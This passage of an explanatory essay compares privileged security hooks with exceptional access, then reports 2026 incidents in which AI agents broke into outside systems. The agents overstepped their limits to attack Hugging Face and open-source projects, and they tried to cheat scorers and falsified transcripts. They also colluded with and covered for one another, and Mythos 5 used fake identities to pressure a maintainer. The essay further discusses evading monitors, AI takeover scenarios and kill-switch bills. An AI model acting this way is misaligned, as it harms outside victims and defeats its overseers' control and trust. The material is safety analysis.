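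Stryker initially found no malicious software. Investigators later found a file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity, but it could not spread. The attackers did not need a malicious program to wipe the devices, because erasing devices is a normal function of Intune. Software that looks for malicious programs is unlikely to flag a genuine command.

Attackers have reached management tools in other ways too. In June 2025 CISA described how ransomware criminals had exploited an unpatched flaw in SimpleHelp, a remote-management program, to reach the customers of a company that sells utility billing software. Some attackers already work for the victim. An engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas company, was sentenced to 32 months in prison for locking its administrators out of the company's network in 2023. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for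 New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that the attack included a $750,000 demand and that records describe plans to target thousands of computers.

CISA's advice after Stryker was to give each administrator only the rights that the job requires, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as wiping. The last measure is threshold authorisation with a threshold of two. Suppose ten administrators can wipe devices, and each account has an independent 2% chance of being compromised in a given year. If one account is enough, the yearly risk is

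$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18.3\%$$

If the attacker needs two accounts, it falls to

$$1 - 0.98^{10} - 10(0.02)(0.98)^9 \approx 1.6\%$$

Cutting the number of such administrators from ten to three, without requiring a second approval, would lower the risk to about 5.9%. These percentages are illustrative and assume that an attacker can't use one stolen account to create another. To prevent that, CISA also recommends a second approval for changes to administrators' roles. Requiring a second approval would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, since the second person would probably have approved the faulty file too.

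### Moving security software out of the kernel

After the crash, Microsoft began helping security companies move their products out of the kernel and into user mode, where ordinary programs run and Windows can restart one that fails. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised a private test version of the new system for the following month. The company made the system generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

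According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows now provides an interface that reports activity involving files, running programs and system settings. A security product running in user mode receives these reports and can block an action. Windows has ways to recover if the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup.

Experts whom Geller interviewed in March had doubts about leaving the kernel. Pavel Yosifovich, who trains programmers in how Windows works, pointed out that user-mode software learned of a new program only after it had started, which might be too late. The new interface lets products block events as well as observe them, which at least partly solves this problem. Jeff Tang, a security consultant, worried about tampering, since an agent in user mode has the same powers as the malicious software it is meant to stop. Criminals already use tools that disable security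 agents. Microsoft offers special protection for important processes, but it is too early to know how well this will prevent tampering.

Few customers will see a difference before 2027. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first products for the end of 2026, while CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and several others planned theirs for the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike describes the new system as a way to "augment" its protection in the kernel, so it will probably keep a kernel driver.

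Moving security agents out of the kernel and into user mode should make another crash like the one in July 2024 less likely. It would have done little to stop the attacks on SolarWinds and Stryker, neither of which depended on a kernel agent. An agent in user mode can still inspect files and block programs on its vendor's instructions, and a management console can still wipe the machine.

### Why defenders want hooks anyway

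Without hooks, many attacks would go undetected and many known flaws would stay unfixed. Some malicious software starts before ordinary programs and can hide from them, so defenders need software that starts earlier. Attackers also change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike sends out detection rules without waiting for the next version of its agent. Releasing the rules more slowly would protect better against mistakes but would leave customers exposed to new attacks for longer.

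The case for update channels is even stronger. The Chinese hackers who entered American telephone companies had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws, and an update fixes such a flaw only if it reaches the machine. Without a central tool, a hospital with 10,000 laptops would have to send someone to each one. At 15 minutes per laptop, a single update would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Remote wiping can also protect patient records when a laptop is stolen.

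Microsoft recommends another defence, allowing only programs on an approved list to run, and expects a well-made list to prevent nearly all malware. This would suit a hospital's check-in terminal better than a researcher's laptop. But someone still has to be able to change the list, and whoever can change it for every machine has privileged access to them all.

Much of this defence comes from companies that sell the products. A count of prevented attacks would be better evidence, but it would be hard to produce because blocking a program prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done. The argument for updates is convincing even without such a count, but the one for giving security agents so much power in the kernel is weaker. Microsoft's redesign suggests that some of that power was unnecessary.

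### How hooks differ from exceptional access

| | Exceptional access | Privileged hooks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system work without it? | Yes, and more securely | Yes, but usually less securely |
| What can its holder do? | Mainly read | Read, change and disable |
| Who chooses it? | A government | Usually the machines' owner |
| Is it open? | Often secret | Usually known and open to testing |
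| How fast can someone revoke it? | Slowly, and copied messages stay exposed | Often within minutes, but damage may come faster |

The first row matters most. Maya and Tom gain nothing from an escrow key in their messenger, so any risk it creates leaves them worse off, even if the public benefits from solved crimes. The hospital does benefit from its security agent and updates, because going without them would remove one danger but expose it to many others.

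Hooks look worse when it comes to what an intruder can do. A security agent on Maya's laptop may be able to see a message before encryption or after decryption, which makes it at least as revealing as an escrow key. A console can also destroy data or stop a factory. On the other hand, victims notice destruction immediately and can restore files from backups, while a thief can read messages for years without anyone knowing, and no backup makes a secret private again. (The SolarWinds hackers used a hook to spy, and theirs was the operation that stayed hidden for nine months.)

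The hospital chose to install the agent, but Maya had no say and can't remove it from her work laptop. Stryker's employees may not have realised that a work email account could put their family photographs at risk. The hospital also has less choice than it seems to if one company supplies a large part of the market, but it can still buy from another company if it distrusts CrowdStrike.

Openness helps defenders find faults. Microsoft analysed the July 2024 crash with tools anyone can download and published the results within eight days. Outside researchers also looked for ways to exploit the bug. Britain's technical capability notices, by contrast, are secret. Vendors keep some secrets too, and companies working on Microsoft's redesign had to sign confidentiality agreements, but customers know that the software has privileged access.

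Privileged access seems safest when it can be revoked, but revocation sometimes fails. An administrator can close a stolen account in minutes, and a vendor can cancel a certificate. At Stryker, though, a wipe command only had to reach the devices before somebody noticed. In the Messer case, the attacker locked out the people who would normally have revoked the access. Changing an escrow key takes longer than closing an account or canceling a certificate, because every phone needs the new key.

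### Which steps hold against human attackers

Hooks fully satisfy the first step of the argument, because an agent or console has to be ready before an attack begins. The second step, that valuable access attracts attackers, also has better evidence here than it has ever had for escrow. SolarWinds attracted a foreign intelligence service, and WaterISAC's *CISA Urges Endpoint Management System Hardening Following Stryker Incident* describes management systems as high-value targets because one intrusion allows rapid action across a whole organisation.

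The third step, that nobody can reliably restrict access to authorised users, holds as a warning about what can happen. Attackers have got in through a build system, an unpatched flaw and a trusted employee. Nobody knows how often this happens, and the same is true of wiretap systems. Better controls clearly reduce the risk, as the calculation for two administrators shows, so some hooks are safer than others.

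Compromising a vendor's channel can expose all its customers, while compromising a management console normally exposes one organisation. The fifth step mostly doesn't hold here, because the system's owner knows about the privileged access and can refuse it. Employees often can't refuse it, however, and an intruder may go unnoticed by everyone, including the owner.

The first three steps therefore apply to hooks that most security experts recommend, and the fourth also applies to a vendor's update channel. The steps show that privileged access is dangerous, but on their own they don't show that nobody should build it. Opponents of exceptional access must also argue that the people who bear the risk get too little in return and have no say. That is fairly easy to defend for an escrow key in a messaging app, but a government can still answer, as Barr did, that the benefit to the public outweighs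 the added risk.

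## What changes when the intruder is a misaligned AI

The intruders in the cases so far were people working for a government or for themselves. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could go after the same access points and privileged hooks. Several AI systems broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, which gives some evidence of how such an intruder behaves. All of them were agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reading the results. They overstepped their limits while trying to complete a task. The published investigations did not find an agent breaking in to serve a lasting aim of its own, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. That case, which worries people most, is still hypothetical.

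### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages in the store they downloaded software packages from. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation group METR reconstructed the attack from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. On the morning of 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. The last significant attack came on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access.

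The agents were looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer, and many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in ExploitGym. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret strings that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

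Agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems. According to METR, OpenAI has said that this continued after 13 July, and that by 19 July the agents had administrator rights on the machines running the package store. METR did not investigate these events.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,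 and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

In September Anthropic assessed four more incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems because of a mistake in setting up the tests. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task.

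No AI is publicly known to have taken over an access point that a law required. The agents in these incidents instead relied on leaked credentials, ordinary software flaws and deception, but their behaviour is still evidence about a new type of intruder.

### Who holds the capability, and who wants it

The argument against exceptional access still begins with the premise that someone must hold a standing capability, but the holder may now be an AI.

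The second step, that valuable access attracts attackers, needs more revision. It assumes an intruder who weighs the value of the access against the effort and risk. A foreign intelligence service would probably not have attacked Hugging Face to learn how a benchmark was scored. A task-driven agent may attack anything that seems to block its task, so an owner can't judge the danger by asking who would want the data. Such an agent also has no reason to seek Maya's messages to Tom unless they help with its task.

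Deterrence is also weaker against a misaligned AI. Criminals fear prison, and spies fear losing a method that took years to develop. METR describes agents that recruited others with little of their budget left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. Because the recruits were near the end of their runs, they had little to lose by their own reckoning.

The agents paid most attention to systems that judged them. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, in every observed case to fool the scorer rather than a human. If this pattern holds for later systems, the hooks most at risk from an AI will be those that monitor, grade or restrict it. An AI with lasting aims would have even more reason to attack these hooks, because they could stop it from pursuing its aims.

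### The falling cost of finding a way in

The third step is that nobody can reliably restrict access to authorised users. How far this holds depends partly on how hard flaws are to find, and AI is making them easier to find. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). No model could complete any of those tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated takeover of a company's network, a chain of 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

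These are success rates and not prices. But skilled labour is a large part of the cost of a human attack, and another copy of a model costs only the computing time. A 30% success rate is therefore more dangerous in an AI than in a person, since ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%$$

Failed attempts can give the attacker away, however. Suppose the AI keeps trying, each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, and each failure has a chance $d$ of alerting a defender who then ends the whole campaign. The chance that the AI gets in before anyone stops it is

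$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,d}$$

With $s$ at 30%, the intruder's chance of eventually succeeding is 81% if defenders notice one failure in ten, and 46% if they notice half. Monitoring is therefore more effective against an intruder that relies on repeated attempts than against one that needs a single careful attempt. The formula assumes that a defender can shut out every copy at once, which is hard if the copies work from different places.

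An access feature would be more vulnerable to AI searches for flaws than most code. New code brings new flaws, and those in encryption software have often survived for years because nobody looked in the right place. When AI makes searching easy, somebody will look there. Defenders can search too, and they can start before the product goes on sale. But a secret order limits which defenders may examine the feature, while an attacker who has the app can take it apart without permission.

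### When the AI already has the password

An AI that runs an organisation's defences does not need to find a flaw in them to do damage. Suppose the hospital from the previous section gives an agent an administrator's account on its device-management console and tells it to have every laptop running the new security settings by Friday. On Friday morning, 300 laptops have not responded. If the agent wipes them, they will reinstall with the right settings, and its report will show that every laptop complies. The agent's credentials are genuine and allow it to wipe devices, so the console sends the command and the doctors lose whatever they had not backed up.

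Nobody stole anything in this example, and every check worked as its designers intended. Access controls verify who is making a request. This is useful because organisations choose whom to authorise, know roughly what those people want and can punish them for abuse. If the holder of a genuine account pursues aims that nobody intended, the defender can no longer tell which commands are safe by checking whether the user is authorised.

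The OpenAI agents are a milder example. They were authorised users of the package store, and they used the minimal permissions they needed to install software to leave messages there, which its owners had not thought of. They later obtained administrator rights as well. AISI draws the same lesson from its own incident, warning of harm from agents in a "privileged-access setting" that act beyond their authorised scope.

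Telling an agent clearly what it may not do does not always stop it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed AISI's incident in a simulation that started just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. At that point the model was working from a summary of its earlier progress, which the researchers edited to say, in up to 16 different ways, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in three samples out of 25.

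So the instruction did help a great deal, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for an account that can erase a hospital's laptops. The result is also an awkward one for anyone who vets a model by interviewing it. Mythos 5 gave the right answer and then acted differently. (The researchers suspect that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about that training to confirm it.)

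Human insiders abuse their accounts too, as the engineer at Messer did. An AI insider is worse in one respect, because a vendor may sell the same model to thousands of organisations, and every copy will have the same flaws. But an AI insider is easier to vet and restrict. The hospital can't put a job applicant through 100 simulated temptations and read the applicant's thoughts, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues did roughly that with eight models. An employer can also give an agent a narrow account that expires when the task ends, which few human administrators would tolerate.

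The sensible response is to limit what an account can do, even when its holder is authorized to use it. AISI (2026) now applies this principle to its tests, saying the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Copies that approve each other's requests

After the Stryker attack, CISA recommended that a second administrator approve any drastic action. This works with human administrators because an attacker who has tricked or bribed one still needs the other's approval. If both are copies of one model, an argument that persuades the first will probably persuade the second, and a hidden aim in the first will also be in the second. Requiring approval from more copies therefore hardly helps.

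In the July attack, for example, the agents developed their own rules for working together, with labels such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to keep them from getting in each other's way. These rules resembled a system of checks, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined it. They recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but went along partly from a general tendency to help their "peers", in METR's word. At least one agent refused, but this did not stop the others.

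METR then ran into a version of the same problem when it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, which were too numerous for it to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also been copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one episode, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face project, with a harmless-sounding description. The copy that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from the message board, but that approval came from the other attackers. METR saw no sign that either analysis agent was lying, but said it could not rule this out.

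Copies can still be useful reviewers, though. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the systems were real. A fresh copy has not spent twenty hours on the task, so it has less reason to explain the evidence away. The benefit may disappear once the reviewer sees the original's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors read that reasoning, accepted that the environment was simulated, and would have missed the incident. Other kinds of monitors would have caught it, including filters that block dangerous actions as they happen.

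A hospital that has to use one model to both propose and review commands should therefore give the reviewing copy the proposed command and the raw facts, but not the first copy's justification. This would help if the first copy had reasoned its way into a bad decision. It would do little against a model with a lasting hidden aim, because every copy would share that aim and could recognise an opportunity without communicating with the others. It is much safer to have a person review a command to wipe 300 laptops.

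### How far one intrusion spreads, and who notices

The fourth step holds that one compromise exposes everyone. The SolarWinds hackers went after only a small share of up to 18,000 exposed customers, because each further intrusion took skilled work. If taking over a network takes a person 20 hours, as AISI estimated for its simulation, then attacking all 18,000 would take

$$18{,}000 \times 20 = 360{,}000 \ \text{hours}$$

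or about 200 years of full-time work by one person. An AI could set a separate copy to work on each customer. At the 30% success rate from the simulation, the copies would take over some 5,400 networks in about the time that one attempt takes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a single experiment, so the number of copies is realistic for anyone with a large company's computers.

Real networks differ from a simulation, and an attack on this scale would be very hard to hide. That is much more of an obstacle to spying for nine months than to sending a destructive command, which takes only a few minutes. AI therefore makes privileged hooks more like an escrow key, with which exploiting each additional victim takes almost no effort.

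The fifth step concerns detection and refusal. AISI's security team noticed traffic going through the anonymity network Tor on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins but missed one from January 2026, which it didn't find until August. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, but added, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

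Investigators of today's agents have a great advantage over those who studied the Athens intrusion, because a model usually writes out its reasoning as it works and its developer can keep the text. But an agent may be able to falsify that record. In July some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such substitutions, all of them small tests. After someone publicly challenged Mythos 5, it edited its earlier activity on the open-source project to look harmless.

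An organisation can refuse to give an AI agent an administrator's account. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainer had no such choice, because they had no part in the tests that harmed or threatened them.

### Does a very capable AI need a hook?

A sceptic could argue that removing a hook achieves nothing, because an AI good enough to be a serious threat will find its own way in. The 2026 incidents give this argument some support, since the agents managed without a hook. The hackers who entered the American telephone companies probably did too.

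But practical obstacles stopped many of the attempts. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the models' reasoning when they held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
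| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if somebody made the attack easier. Even simple obstacles could be enough to stop an attack. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get an email account or pass the test that the code-sharing site GitHub uses to block automated sign-ups. A ready-made hook would remove such obstacles.

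(The figures need some caution. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which they were. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that somebody was testing their alignment, so their low rates may partly reflect good behaviour under observation.)

A little arithmetic shows when the sceptic is right. Let $p$ be the chance that an AI gets in by ordinary routes, and $h$ the chance that it can take over the hook if those fail. The hook then adds

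$$(1-p)\,h$$

to the risk. Suppose that an AI is about as good at one as at the other, so that $h = p$. For a weak AI with a 5% chance, the hook adds about 5 percentage points. At 50% it adds 25 points, and at 99% only one. The sceptic's argument holds for an AI that almost never fails. Hooks matter most for systems of middling ability, and a model that takes over a simulated network three times in ten is one of those.

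By the same arithmetic, a defensive hook can lower the total risk of a break-in, while exceptional access only adds to it. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of getting into the hospital's laptops, and a security agent cuts this to 10% but gives the AI another 10% chance through the agent's own hook. The total risk falls to $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$. An escrow key with the same 10% risk blocks no attacks, so using it instead of the agent raises the total from 30% to $1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = 37\%$. These numbers are invented, and a bad enough hook would leave the hospital less safe than having no agent.

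Even an AI that could break into any system might prefer to use an access hook, because a genuine command travels quickly and looks normal. An AI that already operates the hook could misuse it without being especially capable, so the sceptic's argument doesn't apply in that case.

### One strong defence or many smaller ones

If AI systems may attack the defences, it matters how many defences there are and who runs them. The best-known exchange on this began with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several others. In its worse ending, a misaligned AI wins the trust of the company and government that rely on it, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

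Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the second-best AI could be installing air filters and virus detectors while the best one built factories. He said such defences would work only if local authorities outside the leading AI's control ran physical security, the AI could not hack all of their defences at once, and it did not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody saw a need for defence.

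He concluded from this that societies should prefer to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. He wrote that top-down defences "could easily be subverted by a powerful AI and turned into its offense". This is the argument against exceptional access, applied to a surveillance or security system instead of an escrow key.

Buterin also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers will use AI to find bugs before they release a program. His evidence is thin, since it includes a trend line of bug rates that an AI research tool compiled, but the mechanism is plausible. He makes an exception for flaws that arise because human intentions are complicated and hard to specify, though he thinks it doesn't matter for a question as simple as whether an attacker can take control of a vital machine. The exception does bear on access mandates, because an exceptional-access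 system has to tell lawful requests from unlawful ones across many agencies and countries, which is much harder to specify. AI could remove every memory error from such a system and still leave it open to a trick like Tromer's, in which the police hand over the wrong phone in good faith.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that armour is preferable where feasible, but that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't put everybody in body armour. He thought superintelligence was similar, in that it might be acceptable for weaker AIs to be misaligned, but the most powerful ones at any given time had to be aligned. He also feared that a defender six months behind the leading AI would lose.

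Abram Demski added in the same discussion that the defences would come from AI. If the best AIs were misaligned and allied, they could fail to produce the defences that mattered, or produce poor ones. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their models with similar methods on similar data, and the models could share the same flaws. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains.

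Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could have human experts list the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo answered that the staff would never agree on whether a gap was sinister or just a difference of opinion. Finnveden thought the test might work if the whole company took it seriously, and Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation.

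Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI and wants international coordination to govern development. They disagree mainly about whether there will be trustworthy AIs close enough behind the leader to be useful. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the simulated exercises, results for models from a single company ranged from 0% to 60%, so similar training does not guarantee identical faults, and one model might usefully check another. But two different OpenAI models cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. All of these systems are far less powerful than the one in *AI 2027*.

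For ordinary security, Buterin's advice to disperse defences is good up to a point, because it limits how much one breach can expose. But it also leaves many small organisations to protect themselves, and plenty will do it badly, leaving known flaws unfixed for years. A reasonable middle course is for the vendor to write each update and each customer to decide when to install it, as CrowdStrike now allows for its detection rules. This keeps most of the benefit of central expertise and gives the vendor, or an AI in control of the vendor, less power to change every machine at once.

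### Loyal AI in the wrong hands

The discussion so far assumes that the AI disobeys, but Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has examined what could happen if an AI obeys only a small group. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such a group could use advanced AI to seize power. The group might have exclusive access to systems with exceptional abilities in hacking, planning or weapons design. It might also give an AI a secret loyalty, so that the AI appears to serve the public or a company while working for the group.

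Privileged hooks would make this easier. In the past, anyone who wanted to abuse a national wiretapping system needed technicians, clerks and analysts to cooperate, and some of them might have refused or told a journalist. An obedient AI could do all their jobs. The person giving the orders might be a minister or a chief executive who is authorized to use the system, so a credential check would find nothing wrong, as with the hospital's agent. In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo also worried about company executives and a president gaining vast unaccountable power by aligning the AIs to themselves.

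This complicates his demand that the strongest AIs be aligned, because it matters greatly whom they are aligned with. Making an AI always obey its authorised operator is the right protection against a misaligned AI, but it doesn't help if the operator is corrupt. Requiring several independent institutions to approve the most dangerous actions would help in both cases, provided that they don't all rely on the same model to decide.

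## Mandatory shutdown and location controls for AI systems and chips

Two bills before the US Congress would make controls over AI compulsory. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the biggest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the government order them to do so. The Chip Security Act would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of those chips, cites the Clipper chip as a warning against built-in controls. The comparison is weaker for controls that can only locate a chip, because they are much less dangerous than controls that can stop it.

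### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill covers an AI system if its development took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

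Such a company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through CISA. The department would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system down or switching customers to an earlier version.

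An emergency shutdown would go like this:

1. The department consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. It orders the company to take proportionate action, which can mean a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order and warns users where practicable. It preserves its logs and the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the shutdown is reversible.
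4. The department verifies that the company has complied and reports to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The department has five days to answer a request, and silence counts as a refusal. Asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

Unlike a British technical capability notice, the order doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand. A company that defies an order risks a fine of up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the average daily revenue from the smallest system the bill covers. Few companies would refuse to comply while waiting for a court to rule.

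The bill would not give the government its own shutdown button. This is a strength, because it creates no new connection between a government network and the companies' computers. An intruder would have to break into a company or trick it with a forged order, and the bill sets no procedure for checking that an order is genuine.

An incident is covered if the AI interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides what it is doing from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage that nobody intended. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, is also covered.

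All of these have to happen outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill might therefore not have covered the incident that its sponsors cite most often. A lawyer could argue that agents loose on the internet were no longer being tested, but it would be better to settle this in the bill's text.

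The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before then.

### The dispute over a shutdown power

The US government has already caused the shutdown of two AI models without such a law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

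According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the episode exposed the government's enormous power over advanced AI and its lack of a coherent standard for using it. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) likewise complains that officials had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". This is the sponsors' best argument, because it compares the bill with the power officials already use rather than with a government that never intervenes. But the bill leaves the export controls in place, so officials could still use those less precise powers instead.

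Lieu also compares the bill to recalls of food, toys and cars. But a recall requires many people to act over days or weeks, so nobody can trigger one by stealing a password. His other example, an iPhone that its owner can erase remotely, is a closer comparison, and the attack on Stryker showed what happens when someone other than the owner controls such a function.

Supporters quoted in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) say that no law currently guarantees a company can stop its own AI system. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. These attempts are a good reason to want a kill switch, but also a reason to doubt that it would work.

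Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen share that doubt in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They imagine a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They conclude that a kill switch would not solve the problem its supporters worry about and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They favor rigorous testing, secure design and systems that can withstand failures.

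Those measures are worthwhile, but they don't replace a switch, because a company that has tested its model carefully may still need to stop it. The locked-out operators are a reason to require a second way to stop the system, one that doesn't depend on the same passwords. The bill doesn't require one, although sabotage of a shutdown is the first covered incident on its list. If a shutdown were sabotaged, the department could only order the company to try again, and the company would need another way to do it, such as cutting the power.

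Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when. The AI Kill Switch Act names who gives the order but is vaguer about when. Read literally, its definition of lost control could cover a coding agent that deletes a customer's database to "fix" an error, as one did in April, because the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Only the requirement of proportionate action would then protect the model's other customers.

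### Three ways to check where a chip is

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) is aimed instead at smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions by buying chips through other countries. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for covered chips. An August 2025 House version allowed a year.

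The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text from July of that year, lists three main methods and lets the department accept others:

- **Inspections.** Somebody visits the approved data centre and counts the chips. This works even at a site with no internet connection, but chips can leave the day after a visit.
- **Company attestations.** A company with its headquarters in the United States certifies at regular intervals that all its chips are accounted for. It has to show that it keeps continuous, secure control of them. This is cheap, but it depends on the company being honest and well organised.
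- **Location checks by ping.** A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply.

The first two methods add nothing to the chip, so they create no access point for an intruder. They are vulnerable instead to falsified paperwork and bribed inspectors.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

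Supporters hoped to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that location trackers were still under consideration. The next day, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The Act was probably one of them, since it was among the three that the Senate was considering in November, but Congress had not yet released the final text, so this was unconfirmed.

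### How timing a signal limits a chip's distance

Suppose a regulator has a landmark server in Singapore and wants to know whether a chip licensed for a data centre there has gone to China. The check relies on a private key inside the chip:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
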